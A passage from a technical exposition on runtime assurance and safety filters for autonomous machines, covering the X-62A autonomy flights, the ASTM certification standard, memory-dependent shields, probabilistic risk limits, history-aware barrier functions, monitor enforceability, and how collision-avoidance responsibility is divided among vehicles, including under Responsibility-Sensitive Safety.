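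In 2023 the agents flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The programme made 21 test flights in all and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software.

The X-62A has automatic "safety trips", first proved by engineers in the late 1990s, that monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. The safety pilot can also disconnect the controller at any time. The X-62A therefore relies on a human as part of its fallback, whereas Auto GCAS protects against the pilot's mistakes.

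Chief test pilot Bill Gray told The Air Current that the trips protect the aircraft "very, very well", and that every test with the agents counted as low risk, no more dangerous than an ordinary F-16 flight. During the dogfights, the safety pilots never had to use their switch. This is encouraging but weak evidence about the automatic envelope, because Kohler does not report how often the trips intervened, and the agents may have stayed within the limits by themselves. The flights show that test pilots could try unverified agents in a real fighter under these protections, but not that the envelope prevented an accident.

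In April 2026, agents used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft. DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School* reports 27 such intercepts over eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* also describes tests of new safety rules that prevent an agent from exceeding limits its users set, but gives no results for them. Six other F-16s now fly with autonomy software in Florida. According to Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026), a human pilot still controls take-off and can override the software.

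### A standard for certification

Civil aviation needs a way to approve such designs without relying on a test pilot. The standards organisation ASTM issued a standard for runtime assurance in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), remains the active version. It is mainly for unmanned aircraft, but designers can apply parts of it to crewed ones.

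The standard describes a Simplex architecture under different names. Its "complex function" is the primary controller, its "recovery function" is the fallback, and its safety monitor and switch together make up the decision module. An appendix on ground collision avoidance classes the pilot as the "unassured function", on the grounds that a pilot's licence provides some evidence of reliability but does not fully address the ways people fail.

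It adds an input manager, which checks data before the other parts use them. The manager rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees, and uses known models of behaviour to compare independent measurements. This could catch some sensor faults that would otherwise mislead both the monitor and the fallback.

Designers must also calculate the system's *coverage*, the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect a problem and at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. The aircraft may rely on runtime assurance only in those conditions. For a ground-collision system, a region without a terrain map would fall outside the coverage even if the pull-up worked.

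Other requirements cover delays, failed components and abrupt changes during switching. ASTM also recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate and warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poor primary controller. Designers who follow this guidance may be able to upgrade the primary controller after certification with few changes to the approval.

The ASTM standard offers a route to approval, but following it does not certify an aircraft. When ASTM wrote the 2021 version, regulators had no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such functions.

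A rough calculation shows how demanding certification could be. If a learned controller needs rescuing once in 100,000 flight hours and the fallback fails in one rescue out of 1,000, the aircraft suffers an unprevented failure once in 100 million hours. That is ten times the "extremely improbable" rate of one in a billion. Meeting that rate would require a fallback that fails at most once in 10,000 rescues. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 30,000 rescues without a failure, 18 times as many as in the Auto GCAS tests. The calculation assumes that the controller and the fallback fail independently, which would not be true if both relied on the same faulty computer.

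## What is lost when a constraint looks only at the present state?

Some rules depend on what a machine has done as well as where it is now. Suppose a robot works in a building where a dirty room, a washroom and a clean room all open onto one corridor. It may enter the clean room only if it has washed since it was last in the dirty room. On Monday the robot visits the dirty room, washes and returns to the corridor. On Tuesday it washes first, then visits the dirty room. Both runs end in the corridor, where the primary controller proposes to enter the clean room. The rule permits this on Monday and forbids it on Tuesday.

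A filter that receives only the robot's position cannot apply this rule. Its output depends only on the present state and the proposed command, so two runs that reach the same state get the same permissions, whatever happened earlier. If the filter lets the robot into the clean room, the robot breaks the rule on Tuesday. If it keeps the robot out, the robot obeys the rule on both days but can never work there. Such a filter can be safe only by blocking every action that would break the rule after some possible history.

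### Adding history to the state

The standard reply is that the designer chose the wrong state. Suppose the software also stores one bit, d, which it sets to 1 when the robot enters the dirty room and to 0 when the robot washes. The state is now the pair (position, d), and the rule becomes an ordinary constraint that the robot must never be in (clean room, 1). On Monday the robot is in (corridor, 0) and on Tuesday it is in (corridor, 1), so the filter can treat the two days differently.

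The rest of the method then works as before. Four positions and two values of d make eight states, but two of them never occur, because the robot can't be in the washroom with d = 1 or in the dirty room with d = 0. Of the other six, only (clean room, 1) breaks the rule. The shield blocks only one action, entering the clean room from (corridor, 1). The usual induction proof requires that the possible next states depend only on the present state and the action, and the new bit meets this requirement.

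Shields often already contain this kind of memory in the automaton that represents the safety rule. In the water-tank shield, for example, the automaton tracked how recently the valve had moved. The car's speed serves a similar purpose, because a filter that used only position would have to treat a car parked one unit from the wall the same as one travelling at speed 2 at that distance.

### What the extra memory costs

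The designer has to know in advance which parts of the history matter. If the robot also picks up dirt from a trolley it shares with another robot, d stays at 0 and the filter lets a dirty robot into the clean room. The bit also exists only in the computer's memory, so after a restart, sensors can measure the robot's position again but may not be able to recover d. The safe course is then to set d to 1 and send the robot to wash.

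Memory also makes the model larger. Each independent bit can double the number of states, so 20 bits can multiply it by about a million. Jansen and colleagues left the dots out of their Pac-Man model, and each dot is a bit of this kind because it records whether the player has been there.

In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) work out how many positions a shield must store to enforce limits on how sharply a vehicle may move. Each state is a position on a grid, and the shield calculates quantities such as speed and acceleration from recent positions. If the last three positions, one time step apart, were s1, s2 and s3, the latest speed is s3 - s2 and the acceleration is s3 - 2·s2 + s1. Calculating jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, takes four positions. To enforce a limit that involves k + 1 successive positions, the shield needs to store only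 k of them, because the proposed move supplies the last. For an acceleration limit, it stores the present position and the one before it.

They also prove that some rules of this kind cannot be enforced with less memory. In their construction, the environment shows the agent a 0 or a 1, and the agent passes through k - 1 identical cells and must then repeat the number. A shield that stores fewer than k states no longer has the number when the agent must repeat it.

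In the worst case, the work to compute the shield grows with the number of positions raised to the power k + 1. With 1,000 positions, that is a million combinations for a speed limit and 10^12 for a jerk limit. The actual total is much smaller because a vehicle can reach only a few positions in one step. The work shrinks further if the software solves the speed limit first and then considers acceleration only for the histories that remain. On a grid of 471 by 121 cells with four such limits, this approach cut Cano and colleagues' computing time from 48.1 seconds to 19.1, because the early limits ruled out nearly 90% of the candidates. On a slightly larger grid with a faster vehicle and looser limits, the early stages ruled out nothing, and none of their methods finished within a minute.

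Some constraints require unbounded memory. Suppose each wash allows the robot one visit to the clean room, and unused visits carry over. The number of unused visits can grow without limit, so no fixed number of bits can hold it. A designer can cap the count at, say, 15, which takes four bits and makes the rule slightly stricter than intended.

### Limits on the probability of harm

A shield that tolerates some risk may need memory even when the past has left no physical trace. Heck and colleagues show this with a small abstract model, which we can picture as a robot crossing three streets. At each of the first two, it can wait for the lights and cross safely, or cross at once with a 10% chance of an accident. The third street has no lights, so crossing it always carries a 10% chance of an accident. An accident ends the run.

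| First street | Second street | Total chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| wait | wait | 10% |
| cross at once | wait | 19% |
| wait | cross at once | 19% |
| cross at once | cross at once | 27.1% |

With a limit of 20%, the robot may cross either street without waiting for the lights, but not both. Whether it may do so at the second street depends on whether it waited at the first. A shield without memory would have to make the robot always wait at the same street.

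A robot that ran across the first street and survived faces the same dangers from then on as one that waited. Its earlier choice matters only because the limit applies to the whole journey, as judged before the robot sets out.

One bit of memory would be enough in this example, but Heck and colleagues prove that, in general, no amount of memory lets a shield both guarantee the limit and leave every safe agent alone. Their proof uses a second small model, in which a coin toss sends the robot to a left or a right room. In each room it can choose a harmless action or one that always causes harm, and the limit is 50%. An agent that chooses the harmful action in only one room is within the limit, while an agent that chooses it in both causes harm every time.

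Suppose the robot is in the left room and proposes the harmful action. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an agent that would have chosen the harmless action in the right room and was therefore within the limit. If the shield allows the action, it must block the harmful action in the right room, or an agent that chooses harm in both rooms would exceed the limit. But that block interferes with an agent that chooses harm only in the right room, which is also within the limit. A shield that guarantees the limit must therefore overrule some agent that would have met it.

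The same result holds for every limit strictly between 0 and 100%. With a limit of zero, a classical shield has both properties.

Giving the shield the robot's history doesn't help here, because a robot in the left room has never been in the right room. The shield would need information about what the robot would have done there.

An agent can supply this information itself. The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues track the remaining risk budget with an internal monitor, and the agent declares with each action how much budget to assign to each possible next state. The average of these amounts, under the worst-case probabilities the model allows, must not exceed the present budget. In the coin-toss example, the agent could declare 100% for the left room and 0% for the right, which averages 50%. The shield would then allow the harmful action only in the left room.

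They prove that, under mild assumptions, the best agent that follows these rules earns nearly as much reward as the best safe agent. This does not seem to contradict the impossibility result, because the shield no longer has to predict what the agent would do elsewhere. However, the shield now works only with a primary controller that can declare its budgets in advance.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

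Heck and colleagues describe three kinds of shield for agents that make no such declarations. Each kind uses a different assumption about the paths the agent did not take.

An *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on those paths. At each step, it calculates the extra risk of the agent's choice over the safest choice in that state and multiplies it by the probability of reaching that state. It allows choices as long as the running total does not exceed the limit minus the lowest achievable risk.

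In the street example, this allowance is 20% - 10% = 10 percentage points. Crossing the first street at once raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%, which uses 9 of the 10 points, so the shield allows it. Doing the same at the second street would add 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 points, for a total of 17.1, which exceeds the allowance, so the shield blocks it.

An optimistic shield never interferes with a safe agent, but it can fail to stop an unsafe one. In the coin-toss example, it allows the harmful action in both rooms because each room accounts for only 50 points of risk. It can also fail in the street example if the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to wait at the first street and always crosses the second at once. The robot's total risk is then about 23%, but the running total stays below 10 points on both paths, so the shield never intervenes.

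A *pessimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible elsewhere. It permits riskier actions only after the agent has made choices that lower the highest possible risk. In the street example, that risk is 27.1%, which is 7.1 points above the limit. Waiting at the first street lowers it by 8.1 points, so the robot may then cross the second at once. Crossing the first street at once does not lower it, so the shield blocks that choice, even though a robot that then waited at the second street would have been within the limit. Pessimistic shields are always safe, but in the tests they allowed no more than classical shields did.

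A *saturated* shield is safe and cannot allow any further agent without becoming unsafe. In the coin-toss example, one saturated shield allows the harmful action on the left and blocks it on the right, and another does the reverse. Others allow it on both sides with limited probability, for instance up to 30% on the left and 70% on the right. The theorem gives no basis for choosing among these, so someone has to decide which safe agents the shield should allow.

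Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists but give no general method for computing one, so they build shields that approach saturation. Their software starts with a classical shield and goes through a log of the agent's past choices. It permits each choice, when preceded by the same history, if even the worst agent allowed by the enlarged shield would still meet the limit. The order matters because permissions granted early can add risk that leaves too little room under the limit for later ones.

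An online version needs no log. It blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it and may allow it from the next episode on. Updating the shield mid-episode would be unsafe. In the coin-toss example, a shield that starts each run afresh would allow the harmful action in whichever room the robot entered, so harm would occur every time.

Heck and colleagues compared the shields in four simulated tasks. The results below are for a greedy agent, which ignores safety. Each cell gives the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed, with the probability of harm in brackets.

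| Task and limit on harm | Classical shield | Limit on each action's extra risk | Built from a log | Built from a log, without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid, 10% | 2% (0%) | 2% (0%) | 20% (10.0%) | 2% (0%) |
| Power management, 20% | 77% (0%) | 100% (47.9%) | 91% (9.7%) | 92% (15.5%) |
| Drone delivery, 20% | 21% (0%) | 100% (24.0%) | 66% (20.0%) | 24% (5.4%) |
| Larger drone delivery, 20% | 16% (0%) | 92% (13.9%) | 74% (20.0%) | 16% (0%) |

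The shield that limited the extra risk of each action exceeded the overall limit in two tasks, though it happened to work well in the larger drone task. The shields built from a log met the limit every time and allowed far more choices than the classical shield in three of the four tasks. The online version allowed 54% of choices in the smaller drone task, compared with 66% for the version built from a log. In the other tasks, the two versions were within four percentage points of each other.

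Memory mattered most in the slippery grid and the two drone tasks, where the version without it allowed little or nothing beyond what the classical shield allowed. In power management, the version without memory did slightly better, probably because it makes one decision for each state and action instead of a separate one for every history, and so learns faster from the same log.

The online shield could still make at least 700 decisions a second, but it used up to 432 megabytes of extra memory, compared with at most about 11 for the classical shield. It also gets slower as episodes get longer, and the episodes tested lasted only 50 steps. All the guarantees assume that the model's probabilities are exact.

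### A barrier with a fading memory

Barrier functions can use history too. *History-Aware Control Barrier Functionals with Nonsingular Fading-Memory Kernels* (Altunkaya, Demir and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to an aircraft's angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. In the example, this angle must stay below 26 degrees, so the safety margin h is 26 degrees minus the present angle.

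They add a second rule, which limits how quickly the aircraft may use up its margin. The present margin must be at least a fixed fraction θ of a weighted average of past margins, written h̄:

h ≥ θ·h̄, with θ = 0.4.

Each margin's weight depends only on its age and approaches zero for the distant past. In the flight-control tests, margins from about two seconds ago count most, and those older than six seconds together have less than 2% of the total weight.

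To enforce the rule, they define g = h - θ·h̄ and apply the usual barrier condition to it:

dg/dt ≥ -β·g,

where β is a positive constant, like α in an ordinary barrier filter. The command at this instant can change how fast h moves but not how fast h̄ moves. The condition is therefore still linear in the command, and the filter can solve the same kind of quadratic program as before.

If the aircraft starts with h ≥ 0, keeping g at or above zero also keeps h at or above zero. If h did become negative, it would at some moment be at its lowest value so far, say -1. The weighted average of past margins can't be lower than -1, so the rule would require h to be at least -0.4 at that moment, which contradicts h being -1. Altunkaya and colleagues prove this for a wide family of fading weights, so a designer can change the weights within that family without a new proof.

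How much the filter must store depends on the weights. If they decay exponentially, it needs only one extra number, because it can update h̄ from its last value and the present margin. The tests set the weights with a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped curve, and no finite set of linear equations can reproduce that weighting exactly. The software therefore keeps a record of past margins and computes the average from it. On a real computer, an engineer could drop margins older than a few seconds, but this would introduce a small error that the filter would have to allow for.

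To show the effect of history, Altunkaya and colleagues brought a simulated aircraft to almost the same state in three ways. The margin there was 3.93 degrees each time.

| Recent history | Weighted past margin | Margin required | Share of commands allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse (margin fell sharply) | 9.64° | 3.85° | 8% |
| Neutral | 7.16° | 2.86° | 51% |
| Favourable (margin fell less) | 5.38° | 2.15° | 86% |

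A state-only barrier filter, which they had tuned to satisfy both rules, allowed 7% of the commands whatever the history. They also prove that, under the same condition, the best possible filter without memory could allow only the commands that are acceptable after the worst history, which here means 8%. After a favourable history, a filter without memory would therefore block nine-tenths of the commands that this rule permits.

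The main test had 36 cases, combining four sizes of manoeuvre, three recovery times and three histories. In each case, the pilot commanded two hard pulls with a two- to four-second pause between them. Altunkaya and colleagues compared their filter with the state-only filter and with one based on a moving average, which required a weighted sum of the present margin and its average over the last three seconds to stay at or above zero. They tuned both comparison filters on the same 36 cases to follow the commands as closely as possible without breaking either rule. All three filters kept both rules, and the new filter had the lowest tracking error in every case. On average, its error was 27.2% lower than the state-only filter's and 7.0% lower than the moving-average filter's.

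They then shortened the pause to one second without retuning anything. With no filter, the angle of attack reached 30 degrees. The state-only filter kept both rules but followed the commands less closely, with an error of 0.487 g compared with 0.324 g for the new filter after the neutral history. The moving-average filter tracked nearly as well as the new one, with an error of 0.335 g, and kept the angle below 26 degrees. However, it broke the reserve rule by up to 0.85 degrees, even though its own condition held throughout. This is possible because large past margins can keep a weighted sum positive when the present margin is too small.

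After the researchers added the shorter pause to the tuning cases and retuned, the moving-average filter still broke the reserve rule in 17 of 27 further tests, while the new filter kept both rules in all 27.

The comparison somewhat favours the new filter, because the reserve rule is exactly what it enforces and the researchers chose the one-second pause after trying a range of intervals. The aircraft was also a linear model with only two state variables. The proof assumes that some available command always satisfies the condition. Altunkaya and colleagues leave to future work how to ensure this with limited control surfaces.

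### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) stud ​ies security monitors that check each action a program is about to take and halt the program if the action would break the rules. It proves that such monitors can enforce only *safety properties*. In this technical sense, a rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point in the run and nothing that follows can undo it.

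The monitor may base its decision on everything the program has done so far. The clean-room rule is a safety property because the robot breaks it the moment it enters without having washed. Basin (2012) gives another example, history-based access control, in which a program's past actions determine what it may open next. In principle, a monitor can therefore enforce rules about the past if it stores enough of the program's history.

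Later work in the same field showed that limiting a monitor's memory also limits the rules it can enforce. The kind of memory matters as well as the amount. A monitor that lists the rooms the robot has visited, without their order, can't enforce the clean-room rule, because Monday's list and Tuesday's are the same. Storing the last 100 positions doesn't work either, since the robot might wait in the corridor for more than 100 steps after leaving the dirty room. The single bit d is enough because it records the fact the rule depends on for as long as necessary.

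Halting also has to be possible and harmless. A monitor can refuse to open a file, but it can't stop time, and refusing all further commands doesn't stop a moving car. This is why a filter for a physical machine needs a safe set as well as a rule. Halting can even cause the violation the monitor should prevent. Braking at the wrong moment can leave a car on railway tracks. In software, if a program must release any shared resource within ten steps of acquiring it, halting it before the release leaves the resource locked.

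Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, therefore studied monitors that can change a program's actions. An insertion automaton can add actions, a suppression automaton can remove them, and an *edit automaton* can do both. An insertion automaton could release the resource on the program's behalf. Their example of an edit automaton enforces a market's rule that every customer who takes apples must pay for them. It holds back the "take" action until the payment arrives, then carries out both. Most safety filters resemble edit automata, since they replace an unsafe command with another. But they can't hold back a movement for long, because the machine needs some command at every instant.

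Bauer and colleagues prove that edit automata still enforce only safety properties if a program can perform any sequence of actions and the monitor must leave every compliant run untouched. Edit automata can enforce more when the possible runs are restricted. For example, if every program sends a signal before it ends, the monitor can wait for that signal and then release whatever the program still holds.

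### Eventual success and comparisons between runs

A rule that something must eventually happen is not a safety property because, as Phan and colleagues noted for Simplex, there is no particular moment when a system breaks it. A robot that must eventually clean the room can stay in the corridor forever without leaving its safety envelope.

If the rule has a deadline, the designer can make it enforceable by adding the remaining time to the state. For a robot that must clean the room within an hour, the safe set then contains only the states from which it can still finish in time, and the filter can step in before it is too late. This works only if the robot can be sure of finishing from those states whatever its surroundings do, so no such safe set exists if somebody may lock the door.

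Other rules compare one run with another. Suppose a program handles medical records and must not reveal a patient's diagnosis. The message "appointment on Friday" leaks information if the program would have sent a different message for a patient with a different diagnosis, so checking for a leak means comparing this run with one that did not take place. Bauer and colleagues point out that such information-flow rules are not properties of single runs, so a monitor that sees only one run can't enforce them exactly.

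Limits on the probability of harm have the same structure, which explains the result of Heck and colleagues. In the coin-toss example, whether the harmful action in the left room violates the limit depends on what the agent would do in the right room.

Designers usually enforce a stricter rule that is a safety property and implies the one they want. To protect the diagnosis, the monitor could set a bit when the program reads the record and then block every message to the outside. This stops any leak through messages, including one made up of steps that each look harmless, but it also blocks the appointment reminder.

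## Does an envelope say whose behaviour is constrained?

Some safety rules concern several agents at once. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft, a leader and a wingman, that must never come within 30 metres of each other. The constraint set then consists of joint states, which contain the positions and velocities of both aircraft. The distance between the aircraft is the same if they swap places, so the rule does not determine which pilot should turn away. The wingman keeps clear of the leader by a convention that is not part of the constraint.

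A designer can't leave the question open, because the size of the safe set depends on the answer.

### Two cars head-on

Cars A and B drive straight at each other, each at speed 1, so the gap between them closes at speed 2. Each can brake at a rate of up to 1. In *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016) calculate the gap needed to avoid a collision as the square of the closing speed divided by twice the cars' combined braking limit. If both cars brake, they need a gap of 4/(2 × 2) = 1. If only A brakes, they need a gap of 4/(2 × 1) = 2, and A must also be able to reverse, because B keeps coming.

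Suppose the gap is 1.5. If both drivers brake fully, the cars stop 0.5 apart. If only A brakes, it comes to rest after one unit of time, just as B hits it at speed 1. Both cases start from the same joint state, so whether that state belongs to the safe set depends on what A's designer assumes about B.

| Assumption about B | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| B brakes fully | 1 |
| B holds its speed, and A only has to stop before contact | 1.5 |
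| B holds its speed, and A must never be hit | 2 |
| B speeds up at a rate of 0.5 | 4 |
| B speeds up at a rate of 1 | no gap is large enough |

Designers of self-driving cars use assumptions from every part of this range. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) expresses several of them as versions of one Hamilton-Jacobi reachability problem, without trying to settle which is best. One version, "contingency safety", corresponds to the second row. It counts a state as safe if the car can stop without a collision while the other cars behave as expected, even if one of them then hits the stopped car.

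The last row is the worst case, in which B tries to cause a collision and can accelerate as hard as A can brake. A guarantee that holds under this assumption is very strong, but it is rarely possible on a public road. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot ensure that none of them hits it. A rule against ever being in that position would keep the car off public roads.

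### One inequality, many divisions of effort

The barrier condition leaves the same question open. Let h be the gap that would remain if both cars braked fully, which is the present gap minus c²/4, where c is the closing speed. If A brakes at rate a and B at rate b, the condition dh/dt ≥ -α·h becomes

a + b ≥ 2 - 2·α·h/c.

At a gap of 1.5, h is 0.5, so with α = 1 the two rates must add up to at least 1.5. Both cars could brake at 0.75, or one could brake at 1 and the other at 0.5. A single computer controlling both cars could pick any of these, but two separate computers must make compatible choices. If each brakes its own car at only 0.5, which is enough only when the other car brakes at 1, the total is 1 and the cars collide.

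A filter on one car therefore needs an assumption about the other car's command. In *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (Autenrieb and Spiller, 2025), if two vehicles have a communication link, each assumes that the other will mirror its manoeuvre, which splits the responsibility equally. Without a link, each assumes that the other will hold its course. In the head-on example, A's filter would command a braking rate of 0.75 with a link. Without one, it would need a rate of 1.5, which A's brakes cannot deliver, so the quadratic program would have no solution.

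In a large group, every vehicle must also check its constraints with many neighbours, and the more constraints it has, the more likely they are to conflict. Autenrieb and Spiller use an auction to reduce the number. Each vehicle estimates how far it would have to depart from its intended course to enforce a given constraint, and the one with the lower estimate enforces it. At least one vehicle in every pair at risk of colliding must enforce the constraint between them.

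The vehicle responsible for avoiding a collision should not count on help from the one that is not. *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026) proves that vehicles with this kind of allocation avoid collisions if each responsible vehicle never overestimates how much its neighbour will do to move away. In the head-on example, if A is responsible and B holds its speed, A must plan for b = 0, and 1.5 is too small a starting gap.

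### Shares that match ability

Equal sharing can require more braking than the less agile vehicle can produce. Suppose B is a lorry that can brake at only 0.5. At a gap of 1.5, the same calculation gives a required total of about 1.38. Half of that is 0.69, which exceeds the lorry's limit. If the vehicles share the braking in proportion to their limits, the car brakes at 0.92 and the lorry at 0.46, and both are within their limits.

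Wang, Ames and Egerstedt divide the barrier condition in this proportional way. In a test with real robots, three small robots that could accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and a large one limited to 0.5 had to swap corners of a rectangle. The small robots turned aside while the large one kept going. A robot need not know its neighbours' limits in advance. It can start with a low estimate and raise it as it observes them move, and Wang and colleagues prove that the group stays safe as long as no robot overestimates another's limits. They also prove that each robot can have its own value for the constant that sets how fast it may approach the boundary, which lets a designer give one robot priority.

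*Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) considers pairs of robots that move in different ways. It measures how hard each robot can accelerate along the line between them, and keeps each robot's share of the constraint within what that robot can deliver.

Leung and colleagues adjust the assumed limits instead of the shares. In their example, A wants to merge into a lane where B is already travelling fast. They treat B as an opponent with reduced steering and acceleration, because the car cutting in should have to do more to avoid a collision. A keeps its full steering and acceleration but has a lower top speed. These changes substantially alter the set of unsafe states. The risk is that B's driver can still swerve harder than the reduced limits allow, which the calculation no longer covers.

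All these divisions work only if every agent does its part, and even then the agents may get stuck. *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (2019) gives each robot in a pair a share between 0 and 1, either fixed beforehand or agreed between the two. A robot that finds no permitted command slows to a halt, which can deadlock the whole group. Wang and colleagues also observed deadlocks.

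### Learning the shares from human drivers

Human drivers divide the effort all the time without a formula. Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, try to recover their division from data. They define responsibility as an agent's willingness to depart from what it wants to do in order to keep a shared constraint. In the head-on example, if neither driver wants to brake, their model chooses the rates that minimise

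γ·a² + (1 - γ)·b² subject to a + b ≥ 1.5,

leaving aside some small correction terms. The solution is a = 1.5·(1 - γ) and b = 1.5·γ. The weight γ penalises A for braking, so a *larger* γ means that A is less responsible. If we saw A brake at 0.9 and B at 0.6, we could infer that γ was 0.4.

The researchers trained a small neural network to make this inference from recordings of pairs of people in a driving simulator, who had to swap lanes within a short distance. The network learned that when one car started behind but was travelling faster, the slower car usually gave way. When the cars started side by side at the same speed, either driver might go first, and the network averaged this into an equal split in every situation. The results also depend on what each driver wanted to do, which the recordings don't show, so the researchers used a hand-made formula for it.

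Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, address the averaging problem with a model that outputs a range of possible allocations and their probabilities. They trained it on five minutes of drone footage of a real intersection. Nobody can observe a driver's true share of responsibility, so they tested how well the inferred shares predicted where the cars would be over the next second. The model's five versions had average errors of 0.18 to 0.22 metres, compared with 0.41 metres for a prediction that every driver would do what the researchers assumed they wanted. A network that predicted the drivers' commands directly, without inferring responsibility, had a lower error of 0.14 metres. Most cars in the footage were moving at a steady speed, and two of the five versions learned to give every driver the same share at all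 times.

Some of the inferred shares of responsibility look sensible. For example, a car that reached the intersection later took on more responsibility as it approached. But the method describes what drivers tend to do and doesn't guarantee that they will do it. A filter that relied on the simulator data would expect the slower car to yield, and would fail when a driver didn't. It might also turn pushy overtaking into a norm.

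### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, set the division by rule. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is an interpretation of the "duty of care" in law, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The goal is that a self-driving car should never be part of the cause of an accident, which is weaker than never being in one. The model formalises five rules:

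1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not take the right of way; others have to give it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

In a head-on encounter, RSS requires both cars to brake, and the car on the wrong side to brake harder. Suppose both cars travel at speed 1 and react instantly, and the wrong-way car must brake at 1 and the other at 0.5. They need 0.5 and 1 units to stop, so the safe distance is 1.5, which is exactly the gap in the example. If one driver fails to brake as required and the cars collide, that driver is responsible.

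For a car following another, the safe distance is

v·ρ + p·ρ²/2 + (v + p·ρ)²/(2·m) - w²/(2·M),

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front one. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at a rate of M. The rear car speeds up at a rate of p during its response time ρ, and then brakes at a rate of m. For example, take two cars at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, p = 2, m = 4 and M = 8. The safe distance is about 79 metres.

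Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a rear car responding as required never hits the car in front, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than M. If all drivers follow the rules, there are no collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof of the result for motion along the lane.

The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed. If it braked at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car would need about 90 metres, so it could obey RSS and still crash. If a designer assumed that the front car might stop instantly, the safe distance would be about 135 metres, which would make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, so that every driver knows what to expect of the others.

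A fixed division of duties also prevents conflicts between constraints. Under RSS, a car can work out the limit on its acceleration for each nearby car separately and obey the strictest one. If the rules also told drivers to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, a driver between a fast-approaching car and a braking one would have to speed up and slow down at once.

### Who caused the collision?

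RSS assigns responsibility for a crash to whoever failed to respond as required. *Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that needs no traffic rules, only a model of what each agent could have done. For each time step before the crash, the method constructs alternative histories in which some agents switch to the safest available action while the others do what they really did. From the next step on, everyone acts as safely as possible. The method calculates the probability of a crash in each history, then divides responsibility using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages the difference each agent's switch makes over all the orders in which the agents could switch. The final scores add up to 1.

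In the head-on example, if A brakes fully and B never brakes, B scores 1 and A scores 0, because A had no safer action to switch to.

Niu and colleagues tried the method on three types of crash from US government records, which they recreated in a driving simulator. A car that hit a stationary pedestrian scored 1, and the car driving beside it scored 0. A car that left a petrol station and merged into a truck also scored 1. The truck was bound to score 0 because in the model it could only drive on. In the third case, a car made a U-turn and collided with a motorcycle coming along the road. Both scored 0.5 because either could have prevented the crash by stopping, though most people would probably blame the driver who made the U-turn. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out law and social norms and does not yet handle pile-ups.

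With two agents, the measure also doesn't distinguish a crash that either could have prevented alone from one that could have been prevented only if both had acted. Each agent scores 0.5 in both cases, but a better filter on one vehicle would have prevented only the first crash.

### Preventing a collision and not causing one

Moral philosophers draw a similar line between *agent-neutral* aims, which are the same for everyone, and *agent-relative* aims, which refer to the person who has them. "There should be as few killings as possible" gives everyone one shared aim. "Do not kill", as most people understand it, gives each person a rule about their own conduct, and forbids killing one person even to stop someone else from killing two. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), called such rules side constraints and contrasted them with the goal of minimising rights violations.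 Samuel Scheffler, in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), asked how it could be rational to forbid an act that would prevent several more acts of the same kind. A common answer is that other people are not means to a better total, and that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do.

A constraint on a joint state is agent-neutral because it concerns what happens, not who does it. But the duties in RSS are agent-relative. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes this explicit by restating RSS in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. A car is obliged to avoid aggressive driving and permitted to drive assertively.

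The two kinds of rule can require different actions. Suppose a van with failed brakes is rolling towards a crossing full of people. An empty self-driving car in the next lane could pull across and stop the van, but the collision would damage both vehicles. If the constraint is that no vehicle may reach the crossing while people are on it, the filter should make the car pull across. If the constraint is that the car must not cause a collision, the filter should block that move. RSS seems closer to the second constraint. It forbids reckless cutting in, and its fifth rule requires a car to prevent an accident only if it can do so without causing another.

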